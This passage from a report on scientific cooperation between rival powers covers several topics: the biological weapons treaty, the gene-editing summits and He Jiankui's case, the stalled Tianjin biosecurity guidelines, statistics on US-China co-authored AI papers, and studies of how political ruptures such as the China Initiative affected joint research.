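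Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Cheating on biological weapons is unusually easy to hide because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look alike in satellite images and use much of the same equipment.

The scientists may still have been right to support the treaty. In 1972 the Soviet government would almost certainly have refused inspections of its laboratories, so the realistic alternative was probably no treaty. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for many years, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the treaty played a major part in preventing biological weapons from becoming widespread. This is plausible, but the weapons are hard to aim and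 can infect the attacker's own side, so many governments might have avoided them anyway.

Governments tried to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. They were still arguing about verification in Geneva in August 2026. In a United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate insists that verification must be legally binding, and the American delegate refuses to make that the goal. The American government accuses Russia of still having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

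### Human gene editing: a rule that one scientist broke

In April 2015 scientists in Guangzhou reported that they had edited the genes of human embryos. The embryos could not develop into babies, but the work suggested that somebody might soon edit healthy ones. That December the American, British and Chinese academies of science, together with the US National Academy of Medicine, held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee concluded that laboratory research should continue. The committee also said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate.

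The statement had no legal force, and it is hard to find a government that changed its rules because of it. Later that month the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, but a House committee had put this restriction into a spending bill in June, six months before the summit. China's health ministry had already prohibited the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction in 2003, although the penalties were weak.

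In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Lack of contact with foreign experts can't explain this. He had trained at Rice University and Stanford, and had told several American scientists what he was planning. Some tried to talk him out of it, but none alerted the public.

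The experts' message had also become less clear. In 2017 a committee of the American academies said that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions, including that no reasonable alternative existed. He Jiankui's experiment did not meet these conditions, because doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. But critics thought the committee had made edited babies seem inevitable, which may have encouraged somebody who wanted to be first.

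More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo. The legislature then made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable since March 2021 by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In 2024 Chinese guidelines on research ethics again ruled out clinical use.

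The scandal probably did more than the 2015 summit to bring about the new law, since no comparable law appeared in the three years between the summit and the scandal. The summit may still have helped by giving Chinese officials and scientists a standard that their own academy had endorsed, which let them condemn He without seeming to give in to foreign pressure. Restraint also required little sacrifice, because no industry depended on edited babies and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead.

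By 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed the birth of a gene-edited baby outside He's trial. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a clinic could do the procedure privately and the child would look like any other. The world learned of the twins because He wanted recognition and the press was about to reveal his work.

### The Tianjin Guidelines: an American-backed text that American diplomats opposed

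The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists set out ten undemanding principles for researchers and their institutions, such as obeying the law, considering how others could misuse a discovery, and training staff. Laboratories and governments can choose whether to adopt them.

The guidelines grew out of a code of conduct that China and Pakistan proposed at the 2016 review of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research group, approached the university's biosafety centre in late 2020 together with the InterAcademy Partnership, an association of more than 140 scientific academies. The two groups suggested turning the proposed code into guidelines that all three could promote at the United Nations.

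InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes close liaison with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. The State Department also supported the American side of the project, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. In spring 2021 the three organisations held two online workshops with just over 20 participants from 15 countries, a small group to write guidelines for the world's biologists. However, the Chinese government's covering letter, the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, mentions discussions among scientists from 21 countries.

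The guidelines quickly won support. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed them, and many governments spoke in favour of them at a meeting in 2021, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a paper in which China and Pakistan asked the treaty's next review conference, in late 2022, to endorse them. The United States also argued for endorsement, so at that point experts and governments on both sides of the rivalry supported it.

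The conference still failed to endorse the Tianjin Guidelines. The treaty's members decide by consensus, and in 2022 they reached it largely by deleting whatever any member opposed, according to CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). References to the guidelines were among the many things negotiators dropped, according to *What's Next?* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Russia rejected the usual article-by-article review of the treaty. It also wanted the final document to mention its allegations about biological laboratories in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*.

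A working group then spent four years on ways to strengthen the treaty. Its negotiators kept looking for a weaker verb:

| Date | Proposed treatment of the guidelines |
|---|---|
| 2022 | China and Pakistan ask governments to "endorse" them |
| October 2025 | The chair's draft has governments "welcome" them as one useful model |
| August 2026 | A new draft has governments "acknowledge" their development |
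| August 2026 | Iran proposes "take note"; the United States proposes deleting the sentence |

The "welcome" wording comes from the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). When delegates discussed it that December, the United States said it could not agree to a paragraph that named only these guidelines. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) cites this as an example of how political change at home affects a country's position at the talks.

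The August 2026 draft dealt with this objection, at least on paper, by encouraging scientists to use guidelines and codes of conduct in general before it mentioned the Tianjin Guidelines. The American delegate accepted the general sentence but still wanted to remove the one about Tianjin. Russia wanted to keep the Tianjin sentence and remove the general one. Cuba suggested a single sentence that would mention the Tianjin Guidelines alongside other codes. The Chinese delegate said "acknowledge" was the most China could concede, and asked why one country objected. The American delegate did not reply before the chair moved on. Canada, a close American ally, was happy with the draft as it stood.

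India's delegate made a more substantial criticism, pointing out that three non-governmental institutions had produced the guidelines outside the treaty, with 20 participants, and that many countries had taken no part. India was still willing to mention the guidelines as a voluntary model. The working group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, so negotiators may still find wording that everyone accepts. Even then, governments would only have acknowledged a voluntary code, and there is little evidence on whether it has changed what any laboratory does.

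### What separates the cases

| Case | Contact | Agreement | Adoption | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Strong | Strong by the late 1980s | Strong: a binding treaty that governments kept tightening | Good, with lapses that monitoring exposed |
| Biological weapons | Some, but Soviet weapons scientists hid their work | Partial: leading Soviet biologists thought the weapons useful | Strong: a binding treaty | Failed: the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
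| Human gene editing | Strong | Fairly strong, but open to later clinical use | Mixed: national rules, some older than the summit and some prompted by the scandal | Good as far as anyone knows, after one scientist's breach |
| Tianjin Guidelines | Strong | Strong, on a text that asks for little | Failed so far in the treaty talks | Nothing to comply with |

Prior contact between researchers does little to explain why these cases turned out differently. The Tianjin Guidelines came out of close collaboration and had help from both governments, yet they have achieved less than the ozone scientists' work. He Jiankui also had plenty of foreign contacts. Contact may still be necessary, but all four cases had it, so they can't show what happens without it.

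How much a government must give up matters more, but it doesn't explain every case. Cross suggests that experts find it harder to persuade governments when a change of policy is expensive, and ozone and gene editing fit this. But the United States opposed even a mention of the Tianjin Guidelines, although accepting one would have meant giving up almost nothing. When a text has so little practical effect, governments may care more about whose name is on it. A document named after a Chinese city gives China some prestige, which could be why the United States objected, although its delegates didn't say so.

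Military value and the difficulty of verification seem to matter most for compliance. Biological weapons were the only case that offered a government a possible military advantage, and the only one in which a government cheated on a large scale. But they were also much harder to monitor than CFCs, so this comparison can't show which of the two conditions led to the cheating. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk suggests that verification does not always stop a government from cheating over a weapon it wants, but does make the cheating easier to expose and reverse.

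Cross also summarises research on when experts are persuasive. They do better, for instance, when the problem concerns nature rather than society, when they have good numerical data, and when they try to shape the early debate rather than the final decision. The ozone scientists had all of these advantages. But these conditions only help predict whether governments will listen to experts. In 1972, they would not have helped anyone foresee that the Soviet Union would sign a treaty and break it.

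The cases also have different decision rules. The Montreal Protocol could enter into force once 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and China could pass its law on embryos without any other country's consent. The Tianjin Guidelines need the consent of every participating country. If each of 190 countries had only a 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, and they decided independently, the chance of no objection would be 0.99 to the power 190, or about 15%. Real governments influence one another, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows why failure in a forum that requires unanimity is weak evidence that the experts did poor work.

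Four cases are too few to provide a reliable formula. Even if each of the four main conditions (cost, verification, military value and prior contact) is simply present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. In the successes, restraint was easiest when it was inexpensive, visible and of no military importance, but governments may manage that kind of restraint without much help from experts. Ozone is the important exception, because without chemists and their instruments nobody would have known that refrigerators and spray cans were dangerous. Experts may therefore make the most difference where only they can detect a danger and governments can afford to stop it once they know.

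## Counts of co-authored papers between the United States and China

American and Chinese researchers published more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Gabbott took these papers as a sign of the researchers' willingness to cooperate. People who count the papers disagree about whether the collaboration is growing or shrinking, mostly because they measure different things. The number of joint AI papers kept rising until at least 2021. Their share of all AI papers has probably been falling since about 2019, and their number relative to the number expected by chance has been falling since the early 2000s.

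### Number, share and chance

The magazine WIRED counted the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that had authors at institutions in both the United States and China. It found 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but the total number of papers rose by 18%, so the joint share fell from 2.98% to 2.67%.

Neither change on its own is strong evidence of a real shift. If every paper had the same fixed probability of being a joint one, the share would still change by at least this much by chance about a third of the time.

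The 2026 count will be even harder to interpret. On 23 March the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that seemed to bar everyone at institutions under American sanctions. Four days later they apologised and narrowed the rule, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Even so, the China Association for Science and Technology said it would not count papers at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said many colleagues would not submit papers. If the number of joint papers at NeurIPS falls, part of the reason may be that the same people published them elsewhere.

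Number and share both leave out how often two countries would work together if they chose partners at random. Suppose that Norland and Sudland, the invented rivals from earlier sections, start out as middling scientific powers and ten years later dominate world research:

| | At first | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| International papers each country takes part in | 400 | 2,000 |
| Joint papers between the two | 80 | 400 |
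| Joint papers as a share of each country's international papers | 20% | 20% |
| Joint papers if partners were random | 100 | 1,000 |
| Actual joint papers relative to chance | 80% | 40% |

The number of joint papers is five times as high, the share hasn't changed, and the number relative to chance has halved. The last figure fell because Sudland now makes up much more of the pool of potential foreign partners for Norland's researchers, while the share of papers written with Sudland has stayed the same.

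### Fewer joint papers than chance would produce

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. In its example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians in 2021, but the 198 were about 5% of Italy's international papers, while the 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's. France therefore matters more to Tunisia than to Italy, even though it wrote fewer papers with Tunisia.

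For each year, they built a network with a link between any two countries whose researchers had written papers together, and gave each link a weight equal to the number of papers. They then generated 500 random networks in which each country had, on average, the same number of partner countries and the same number of joint papers as in reality. The average over these networks gives the expected number of papers for each pair. The result for a pair is a z-score:

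z = (actual papers − expected papers) / standard deviation across the random networks

A z-score of 2 means researchers from the two countries wrote two standard deviations more papers together than expected, and a negative score means they wrote fewer than expected. Gallo and colleagues also calculated z-scores for citations to see whose work each country's researchers were using.

The United States and China scored below expectation on both measures, and the gap widened from 2000 to 2021. The number of joint papers rose throughout, and since 2008 no other pair of countries has written more, but the expected number was higher and grew faster. The random networks match each country's totals only on average, which makes them vary more and pulls the z-scores towards zero. When Gallo and colleagues corrected for this, the gap became more significant.

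The gap was widening long before the Trump administration launched the China Initiative, its 2018 campaign against economic espionage, so recent politics cannot have been the original cause. In the 2000s the two governments were mostly encouraging scientific ties.

Rivalry may explain little of the gap. Gallo and colleagues found that the European Union's most productive countries, such as Germany, France and Italy, were also drifting apart from one another while drawing closer to smaller neighbours. These countries are allies with open borders and joint research funds. Large scientific powers may have enough good partners at home, and smaller countries may have more reason to look for a big partner. The random networks also ignore distance and language, which would reduce collaboration between Americans and Chinese even if their governments were friendly. The z-scores are therefore good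 evidence that something limits joint work between the two countries, but weak evidence that the cause is hostility.

### Countries with growing ties to both

Gallo and colleagues also traced how the 30 countries with the most AI papers moved relative to the United States and China between 2000 and 2021, combining joint papers with citations:

- France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.
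- Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China.
- India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States.
- A larger group, including Brazil, Russia and Spain, moved closer to China without a clear trend towards or away from the United States.

These are trends, so a country can move away from the United States and still work with it more than chance would predict, as India did. Some of the placements also depend on the method used. Australia moved closer only to China in the main analysis, but to both countries after the correction for variance.

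Gallo and colleagues call the countries that moved closer to both the United States and China "bridge countries", and think they could keep knowledge flowing between the two camps and make incompatible regulation less likely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend strengthening "bridge" nations. This is plausible, but counts of co-authored papers can't show that knowledge passes from one camp to the other through these countries. For example, one laboratory in Paris might work with Stanford and another with Tsinghua without the two Paris laboratories ever speaking to each other.

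Governments can also weaken such ties quickly. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that grants from Australia's main research funder for projects with partners in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Italy's ties with China, by contrast, have deepened since the early 2010s, partly because Italy's research system was short of money and China's was not.

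### Why studies date the decline differently

ASPI's analysis covers more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, of which AI is only a part. It puts the peak of American-Chinese collaboration in 2019. ASPI gives a joint paper less weight if authors from other countries also took part, and it adjusts for growth by calculating "collaboration intensity":

intensity = weighted joint papers / √(China's output × American output)

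If Chinese output quadruples while American output stays the same, the denominator doubles, so researchers in the two countries must write twice as many joint papers to keep the intensity constant. By this measure, American-Chinese collaboration is falling back towards its 2005 level. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, and in slightly more than a quarter by the time of the analysis.

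ASPI concludes that policies to protect research from China are having an effect. The timing fits, but the pandemic also began just after the peak. ASPI isn't a neutral judge of whether tighter rules worked, because it had warned in 2018 about Australian universities' work with the Chinese military.

Zhang and colleagues analysed 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases. A network led by the West (2000–2009) gave way to one with two centres as China rose (2010–2016). Collaboration then peaked despite political strain (2017–2021), and since 2022 the network has been splitting into rival clusters. According to The Wire China, AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019. Gallo and colleagues found that the decline started much earlier, which is consistent with a 2019 peak because joint work can keep growing for two decades while falling further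 behind what random pairing would predict.

Across all the sciences, the decline may have started slightly earlier. Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* describes an analysis by the publisher Springer Nature's team in China. In 2018, 26.6% of China's papers, or about 110,000, had foreign co-authors. By 2023 the share had fallen by 7.2%, mainly because the share with American co-authors fell by 6.4% from its 2017 peak. If these are percentage points, as they presumably are, about 147,000 Chinese papers had foreign co-authors in 2023. That is a third more than in 2018, despite the smaller share, because China's total output had almost doubled.

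Joint AI papers held up better than those in other fields at first. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University compared its own data with a Japanese government report, which found that the number of American-Chinese papers across all fields fell by 5% in 2021. The Observatory found that the number of joint AI papers rose by about 3% that year. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites Stanford's 2023 AI Index, which put the growth at a similar 2.1%, the slowest since 2010. Since AI research as a whole was growing much faster, the joint papers' share of it must have fallen.

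| Source | Papers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo and colleagues | AI, 2000–2021 | Number relative to chance | Below expectation, with a widening gap |
| Springer Nature | All fields, 2013–2023 | Share of China's papers with American co-authors | Falling since 2017 |
| ASPI | 74 technologies, 2005–2024 | Weighted number and intensity | Falling since 2019, faster for intensity |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI, 2000–2025 | Network analysis | Peak in 2019 |
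| ETO | AI, 2020–2021 | Number | Up about 3% |
| WIRED | NeurIPS, 2024–2025 | Number and share | Number up, share down |

Most of these results are compatible because they use different measures. The more joint work has to grow to keep a measure from falling, the sooner that measure shows a decline. Differences between databases probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. ASPI, Zhang and colleagues and the Springer Nature team all used Web of Science, while Gallo and colleagues used the open database OpenAlex and ETO combined several sources. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which some databases cover better than others.

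The results also depend on how large teams are counted. A paper with nine authors in California and one in Beijing counts as one joint paper, but only 9 of its 45 pairs of authors cross the border. Li and colleagues counted both papers and pairs for 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. In computer vision, the share of papers with authors from more than one country kept rising, to 40% in 2020–2024, while the share of cross-border pairs peaked years earlier. As teams grow, one foreign colleague is still enough to make a paper international.

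Li and colleagues also found that American-Chinese papers made up about 12.4% of international collaboration at these conferences in 2020–2024, more than any other pair of countries. In machine learning, the share was about 8%. They speculate that politics is the reason. In most of the subfields they studied, the share of cross-border pairs peaked in 2010–2014, when relations between the two countries were much better.

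Falling shares of co-authored papers partly reflect changes in how many papers each country publishes. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's contribution to the world's AI papers at 35.91% in 2025 and America's at 12.01%. Even if every American paper had a Chinese co-author, only about a third of Chinese papers would have an American one. In 2000, the United States produced more than five times as many AI papers as China, so every Chinese paper could have had an American co-author.

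The raw number of joint papers is probably the most useful measure of contact between experts. A Chinese researcher who knows an American colleague well enough to write a paper with them can still call that colleague if thousands of other Chinese researchers start publishing on their own. By that measure, contact in AI hasn't collapsed, although a moderate fall since 2021 is quite possible. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China of seeing "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. WIRED found 141 joint papers at that conference, but they were fewer than 3% of the total, so a busy professor could easily fail to notice any.

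### Do joint papers have more impact?

If joint papers are better than others, scientists in both countries have a selfish reason to stay in contact. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) tested whether joint papers have more impact, using more than 5 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually runs the laboratory, and measured impact by citations in the first two years. They compared joint papers with others from the same year that had the same team size and a last author at the same institution.

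Throughout the period, Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than those without. American-led papers saw no citation benefit from Chinese co-authors in the first decade, but a clear one in the last five years.

Joint papers may do better partly because of selection. Researchers who can attract a partner on the other side of the world may be better to begin with, and they are unlikely to put up with a twelve-hour time difference for a dull project. AlShebli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing papers with the same last author, and joint papers still did better, especially in recent years. Better professors therefore don't fully explain the result. But a professor may save the most promising ideas for a foreign partner, and the partner may be unusually good.

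A joint paper also has readers in two countries. AlShebli and colleagues checked for national favouritism by leaving out citations from the lead author's own country, and the pattern remained. But this check still counts citations from the partner's country, including any that an American-led paper gets from China because one of its authors works there. Joint papers were also more likely than other papers to appear at five leading conferences whose reviewers can't see authors' names. This is better evidence, and it suggests that joint papers are better and not just better known, but it doesn't show that collaborating made them better.

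The recent gain for American-led papers may have come about partly because Chinese partners had more to offer by then. Physics World's *Scientific collaborations increasingly more likely to be led by Chinese scientists* (2025) describes a University of Chicago study of all fields that used a computer model to guess who led each team. The study estimated that people at Chinese institutions made up 30% of the leaders of Chinese-American teams in 2010–2012 and 45% in 2023. Political pressure may also have contributed by discouraging people from starting less promising joint papers, which would have raised the average quality of the rest.

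Selection probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller found in *The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research* that international papers in their field generally had more impact, so the advantage isn't special to this pair of countries. AlShebli and colleagues found that China's joint papers with the United States had less impact than those with several other countries, including India, South Korea and Britain. China might therefore find it easier to replace its American partners than many Americans assume.

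### Who the co-authors are, and what they write about

Many joint papers come from people who have moved between the two countries. AlShebli and colleagues found that 42% of AI scientists in the United States who had previously published in China later wrote with colleagues in China, compared with 1.5% of similar scientists who had not moved. For scientists in China, the corresponding figures were 54% and 2.8%. Judging by their names, almost all the scientists who moved had Asian ancestry.

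A returning scientist who finishes a project with a former adviser has real contact across the rivalry, but this differs from Pugwash, where people without any such tie had to learn to trust each other. The contact may also fade. The share of scientists collaborating with American colleagues fell from 57% just after they moved to China to about 36% ten years later. The number of joint papers today therefore partly reflects who could get a visa a decade ago, and current restrictions on movement may keep lowering it for years. Counts of joint papers also leave out migrants who work only with colleagues in their new country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that in studies of top AI papers, researchers originally from China contributed at least as much to American output as researchers from the United States did.

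Some joint papers involve even less contact, because a scientist with posts at both an American and a Chinese university can produce one alone. The number of researchers with such double affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis for Nature reported by Scientific American. Some of the apparent decline in collaboration may therefore come from people who dropped a second job title but kept working with the same colleagues. Multinational companies also make the counts harder to interpret. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) cites a count by the research platform alphaXiv of at least 92 important papers that Microsoft has written with Chinese organisations since 2018. Microsoft has laboratories in China, so some of these papers may come from people working in the same city.

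A joint paper is not an agreement about policy, even if the two teams had never met before. A count of joint papers on AI safety would be the most relevant number, but nobody seems to have published one. ETO's *AI safety* gives only national totals for 2019 to 2024, with 11,829 papers by American authors and 6,772 by Chinese authors. The annual number grew by 66% in the United States and by 365% in China, so there are many more potential partners than before.

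According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, safety makes up about 2% of AI research. If the same is true of the 46,000 joint papers that The National reported, roughly 900 of them concerned safety, or 90 a year. The true number could be lower, because Chinese researchers account for a smaller share of safety research than of AI research in general. ETO's definition of safety is very broad and includes security and related concerns, so only a fraction of the 900 would be about catastrophic risks.

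Counts of papers can also miss useful work. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay published by China Focus, Yaqi Li argues that joint research on AI governance intensified after January 2025, while official cooperation broke down. Li's evidence is meetings and joint documents rather than counts. One is a glossary from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University that sets out American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Negotiators would probably find it more useful than most of the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS.

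## Natural experiments and surveys: what political ruptures do to joint research

The number of joint American-Chinese papers depends on politics, the pandemic, China's growth and where scientists choose to publish. A sudden political break can help separate these causes because it affects some scientists much more than others. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. Several groups of researchers have used this approach to study the American crackdown on scientific ties with China, and another group has used it to study the First World War.

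### Comparing exposed scientists with others

Suppose that the government of Norland, one of the two invented rivals from earlier sections, suddenly starts investigating scientists who work with colleagues in Sudland. Their output falls, but so does everyone else's:

| Papers per scientist per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with partners in Sudland | 6.0 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
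| Scientists with partners in other countries | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.3 |

The exposed scientists published 0.8 fewer papers a year, but they would probably have published 0.3 fewer anyway, so the estimated effect of the investigations is 0.5 fewer papers a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if one group was more productive from the start.

This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the investigations. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check that the groups moved together in earlier years. Even if they did, another event that affects only one group at the same time as the investigations will distort the result. For studies of China, the most worrying such event is the pandemic, when China closed its borders for almost three years.

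The rupture may also affect the comparison group. The estimated effect will be too large if that group receives the grants that the exposed scientists lose, and too small if its members become frightened as well.

### The First World War and the boycott of German science

Scientists are not always keener than their governments on contact with rival countries. In 1914 world science split into an Allied camp and a camp around Germany and Austria-Hungary. The split outlasted the war because Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies. The boycott formally ended only in June 1926.

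Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the damage with papers from 160 leading journals. Relative to citations of research from the author's own country, citations of recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Scientists mostly kept citing the enemy's prewar papers, which suggests that they didn't know about the newer work, rather than that they refused to acknowledge it. The stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals support this explanation. So do conference records:

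| Period | Delay of a German chemistry journal at Harvard | International conferences that barred Germans | German delegates at the mathematicians' congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About 26 days | – | 70 (1912) |
| 1917 | About 500 days | Almost no conferences took place | Organisers had cancelled the 1916 congress |
| 1919–1920 | About 150 days (1919) | All (1919), then about 85% (1920) | 0 (1920) |
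| 1923–1924 | About 100 days (1923) | About 50% (1924) | 0 (1924) |
| 1927–1928 | Almost the prewar delay (1927) | Fewer than 15% | 106 (1928) |

Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 to see whether this isolation harmed research. Some worked in fields that had relied heavily on the enemy's best papers. American biochemists, for example, had relied on German research much more than American biologists had, and after 1914 their output fell by about a third compared with the biologists'. By 1930, scientists in the more reliant fields had still not caught up with the others.

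The war also disrupted science in many other ways. The result holds when Iaria and colleagues allow each field in each camp to have its own good and bad years, and when they leave out chemists, who did most of the work on weapons. But scientists who relied on German papers may also have relied on German instruments and chemicals, and the study can't easily separate the effect of losing the papers from the effect of losing those supplies.

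The 85% figure is also a poor guide to what a rupture would do today. An American can now read a Chinese paper minutes after it goes online, so political tension threatens partnerships, students and shared equipment more than access to published results.

### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases instead involved academics who had failed to mention Chinese posts or money when they applied for American grants. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Caught in the Crossfire* that about 150 academic scientists were openly under investigation and that prosecutors charged two dozen of them. In the best-known case, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the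 charges a year later. Critics accused the government of ethnic profiling, and the department announced the end of the programme on 23 February 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had started its own campaign three months before the China Initiative. It asked universities to look for foreign support that their scientists had not disclosed. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, and about 90% of these cases concerned China.

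Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. From 2019, the first group had about 2% fewer papers in the medical database PubMed, and about 10% fewer citations, than the comparison predicted.

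Most of this effect can't come from the investigations themselves. Even if all 214 scientists were in the exposed group and had stopped working, the group's output would have fallen by only about 0.6%, unless they were unusually productive. If the estimate is right, the main cause was probably caution among people who weren't under investigation. Jia and colleagues found that scientists at universities with publicly known cases fared no worse than those elsewhere, which fits this explanation. Most of the 12 scientists they interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some considered such work risky because any mistake in reporting it might bring intense scrutiny.

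The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and the two groups had followed similar trends until then. It was larger in fields with more Chinese partners, although China's border closures could have produced the same pattern from 2020. Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the papers became worse or other scientists became less willing to cite them.

### Changing topics to keep funding

Some American scientists responded by moving to other subjects. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal research money a year than expected from the comparison group. Its members were also more likely to change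 topics, which the study measured by how far the journals they cited differed from those cited in their earlier papers.

Among scientists who changed topics, those with Chinese ties received about as much federal money as those without. But changing topics gave no clear protection to scientists of Asian descent or to younger scientists. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, scientists who switched had even larger losses.

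These results are weaker evidence than the overall fall in funding, because scientists chose whether to switch. Those who did may have been more adaptable or better at writing grant applications. The data also don't show how many people applied, so the fall in funding could reflect rejections or scientists who decided not to apply.

By the end of 2021, 92% of the exposed group and 95% of the others were still publishing. This three-point difference is small compared with the fears that surveys recorded, but in a group of 6,926 it would amount to about 200 scientists.

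### Chinese researchers who lost American partners

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. Relative to the second group, the first group's citations fell by about 6% after 2018, and its number of papers in top journals fell by about 9%.

These researchers found new partners, but the average standing of their co-authors, measured by earlier publications and citations, declined. Their chance of publishing with a new American co-author in a given year fell by 1.8 percentage points, from about 24.5%, while their chance of having any new co-author did not change. *The Displacement Effects of US-China Political Tensions* (Geng, Wu and Chen, 2025) similarly found that collaboration within China and between China and non-Western countries grew rapidly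 after 2018.

The estimates for individual researchers depend on the assumption that American and European partnerships would have followed the same path without the crackdown. That is plausible, but American visa policy and the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently. The study also leaves out researchers with both kinds of partner, who were on average more accomplished. Aghion and colleagues mention a study by Li and Wang with a similar design that found a considerably smaller effect. They also cite Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), who found no difference in productivity after 2018 between Chinese authors who cited American work and those who cited British work. An effect on Chinese researchers seems likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

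For China as a whole, Aghion and colleagues calculate that without the crackdown its researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. They still call the overall effect relatively modest, since China's output kept growing quickly and its total number of papers was only about 4% lower. The shortfall in top journals isn't very modest, but that estimate is less reliable because the team attributes the whole observed decline in joint papers to American policy and extrapolates from the most exposed researchers to everyone else.

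### What scientists of Chinese descent said

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Many said they were afraid:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 65% worried about collaborating with China.
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45% of those who had received federal grants wanted to avoid applying again.

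At the same time, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations. People who felt threatened had more reason to answer, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that two other surveys gave similar results. However, surveys that recruit people in similar ways can share a bias.

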